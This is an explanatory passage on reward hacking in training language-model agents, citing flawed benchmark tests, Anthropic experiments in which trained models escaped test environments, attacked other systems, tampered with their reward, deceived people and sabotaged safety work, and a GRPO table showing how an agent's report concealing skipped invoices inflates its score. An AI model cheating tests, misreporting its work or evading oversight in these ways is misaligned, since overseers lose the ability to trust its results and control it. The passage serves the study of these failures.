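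Even carefully made tests can have such flaws. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. In 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests required something the description did not mention. An agent trained on such a problem could often pass only by guessing what the test required or getting access to it.

To test the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real ones in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less.

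The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents, since no production model trains on such a concentrated set of flawed tasks. Anthropic presents the link as a hypothesis and says that cheating in training is not the only cause. Misleading instructions probably played a part too, because a model told that it has no internet access has some reason to doubt that a website is real.

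Anthropic warns against inferring the models' motives from their own explanations alone, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). The company had also accidentally trained some models on their private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

Removing every rewarded cheat might not be enough to stop a model from learning to cheat. In an experiment described in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, researchers collected solutions to programming problems from a model that had permission to write code just to pass faulty tests. They deleted every solution that did so and trained a model on the rest without mentioning the permission. That model still exploited tests far more often than it had before training. The essay's explanation is that the remaining solutions carried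 traces of the intention to cheat, and that training on them reinforced this intention.

### Combining ratings and tests

Ratings reward work that looks good to a reader and automatic tests reward work that passes, so they miss different errors. A rater might approve attempt 3, whose repair is correct, without noticing the broken monthly report that the tests catch. A rater who reads the code in attempt 4 would probably object to the missing invoices, which the tests don't detect. Using both signals should help, but how much depends on how the developer combines them.

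If a rater or an AI judge also scores each attempt from 0 to 1, the developer can add this score to the test result or multiply the two before GRPO compares the attempts.

| Attempt | Test | Reader's score | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, sum | Advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1 | +1.52 | +1.70 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 | −1.18 | −0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
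| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | +1 | +0.17 | −0.24 |

Adding the scores greatly reduces the reward for skipping the invoices but still slightly reinforces the behavior, while multiplying them discourages it. Using two signals offers little protection when an attempt gets undeserved high scores on both. If the agent's report conceals the skip and the reader gives attempt 4 a score of 0.9, that attempt's advantage under multiplication rises to +0.89.

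The available evidence on combining RLHF with training in task environments comes from using them in stages. In research Anthropic published in November 2025, a model received hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage safety work, which nobody had trained it to do. The researchers then applied RLHF, in which people usually judge a model's behaviour in chat. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming.

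Changing the instructions during programming training worked better. When the prompt allowed the model to exploit the reward, the model still cheated but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour. Strict warnings against cheating made that misbehaviour worse. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to see itself as breaking rules, so the cheating does not spread into deception and sabotage.

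In August 2026 Anthropic also reported that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking. This result is more encouraging than the one for RLHF in chat, though it comes from the company's tests of its own models.
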